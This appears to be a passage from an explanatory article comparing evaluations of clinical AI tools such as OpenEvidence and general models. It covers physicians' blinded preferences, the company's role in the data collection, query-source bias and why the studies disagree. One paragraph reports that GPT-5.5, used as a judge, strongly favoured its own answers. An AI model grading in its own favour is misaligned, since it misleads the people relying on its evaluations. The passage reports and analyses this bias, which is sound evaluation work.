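*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the study that found OpenEvidence ahead, used a design opposite to the NYU test's in several ways. It took 620 queries from OpenEvidence users and had 149 physicians compare two answers at a time in their own specialty, with the product names hidden. The competing models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search.

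The main measure is the win difference, the share of comparisons a system wins minus the share it loses. For accuracy, with citations hidden, the results were:

| System | Win difference, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | 18.4 to 30.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −9.3 to 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −9.5 to 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −29.1 to −13.3 |

OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, completeness and ease of checking. Many of the preferences were mild, and OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy falls to 9.6 points when only answers that a physician called "much better" count. Against GPT-5.5, it won 45.0% of the accuracy comparisons and lost 14.7%, so the physicians saw no difference in about 40%.

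Feng and colleagues planned the analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and released the questions, answers and ratings. They calculated intervals by resampling questions and then by resampling physicians, and OpenEvidence's interval was nearly the same both ways.

The study's weaknesses are in its data collection. None of the authors works for OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, sent out the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. Slightly more than half of these respondents had OpenEvidence accounts. Users gave OpenEvidence an accuracy lead of 33.8 points and non-users gave it one of 22.6, so familiarity may have helped but cannot account for the whole lead. Answer length does not explain the lead either, since OpenEvidence was still 17.2 points ahead when its answer was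 shorter.

The queries raise the same problem as NYU's, but in the other direction. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may send certain kinds of question to OpenEvidence, and that the company tunes its product to those users. To check, they had the physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence's accuracy lead fell to 14.1 points (interval 3.3 to 25.3). If the fall is real, about ten points of the original lead came from using OpenEvidence's own queries.

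The study also tested language models as judges of the same answers. They usually agreed with the physicians about the best system but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the physicians'. Combining the three judges gave a correlation of −0.07. Unlike NYU's HealthBench panel, these judges had no marking criteria, so the result does not apply directly to that panel. Still, it gives little reason to think that combining judges removes their individual biases.

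### Opposite results on HealthBench

OpenEvidence came last or nearly last in one team's test and first in the other's. Both teams took their questions from HealthBench, so the source of the questions cannot explain the reversal, though the teams drew different samples.

The two studies' results probably differ partly because they used different judges. In the NYU study, language models graded replies against HealthBench's criteria, many of which were written for conversations with patients. In the other study, specialists chose the reply they preferred. A short, well-sourced reply for a doctor could miss several HealthBench criteria and still be the one specialists choose.

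The product may also have changed between the two tests. NYU collected its HealthBench answers from OpenEvidence's website in autumn 2025, and Feng and colleagues used a programming interface in June 2026, partly to avoid damaging the answers by copying them. OpenEvidence could have replaced the underlying model in those nine months. It publishes no version numbers, so nobody can rerun the older product to check.

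| Test | Who ran it | Questions | Judges | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vishwanath and colleagues, doctors' queries | NYU Langone | queries to NYU's GPT | 12 physicians | general models |
| Feng and colleagues | outside academics, with OpenEvidence collecting the data | queries to OpenEvidence | 149 physicians, paid by OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence |
| Wu and colleagues | mainly Stanford and Harvard | Stanford consultations | language models using specialists' ratings | clinical retrieval systems |
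| Licensing exam claim | OpenEvidence | US licensing exam | OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence, at 100% |

Staff of the company Atropos Health have also published a study in which specialised systems outperformed general models. Like the exam claim, it comes from people with a commercial interest in the question.

In both tests on doctors' queries, the winner was the kind of system the doctors had originally asked. A fair comparison would put both sets of queries to the same versions of all the systems, on the same day and through the interfaces doctors use, and have the same specialists judge the replies. Feng and colleagues have released their queries, after having a language model reword each one to remove identifying details. NYU could try the same with its 100.
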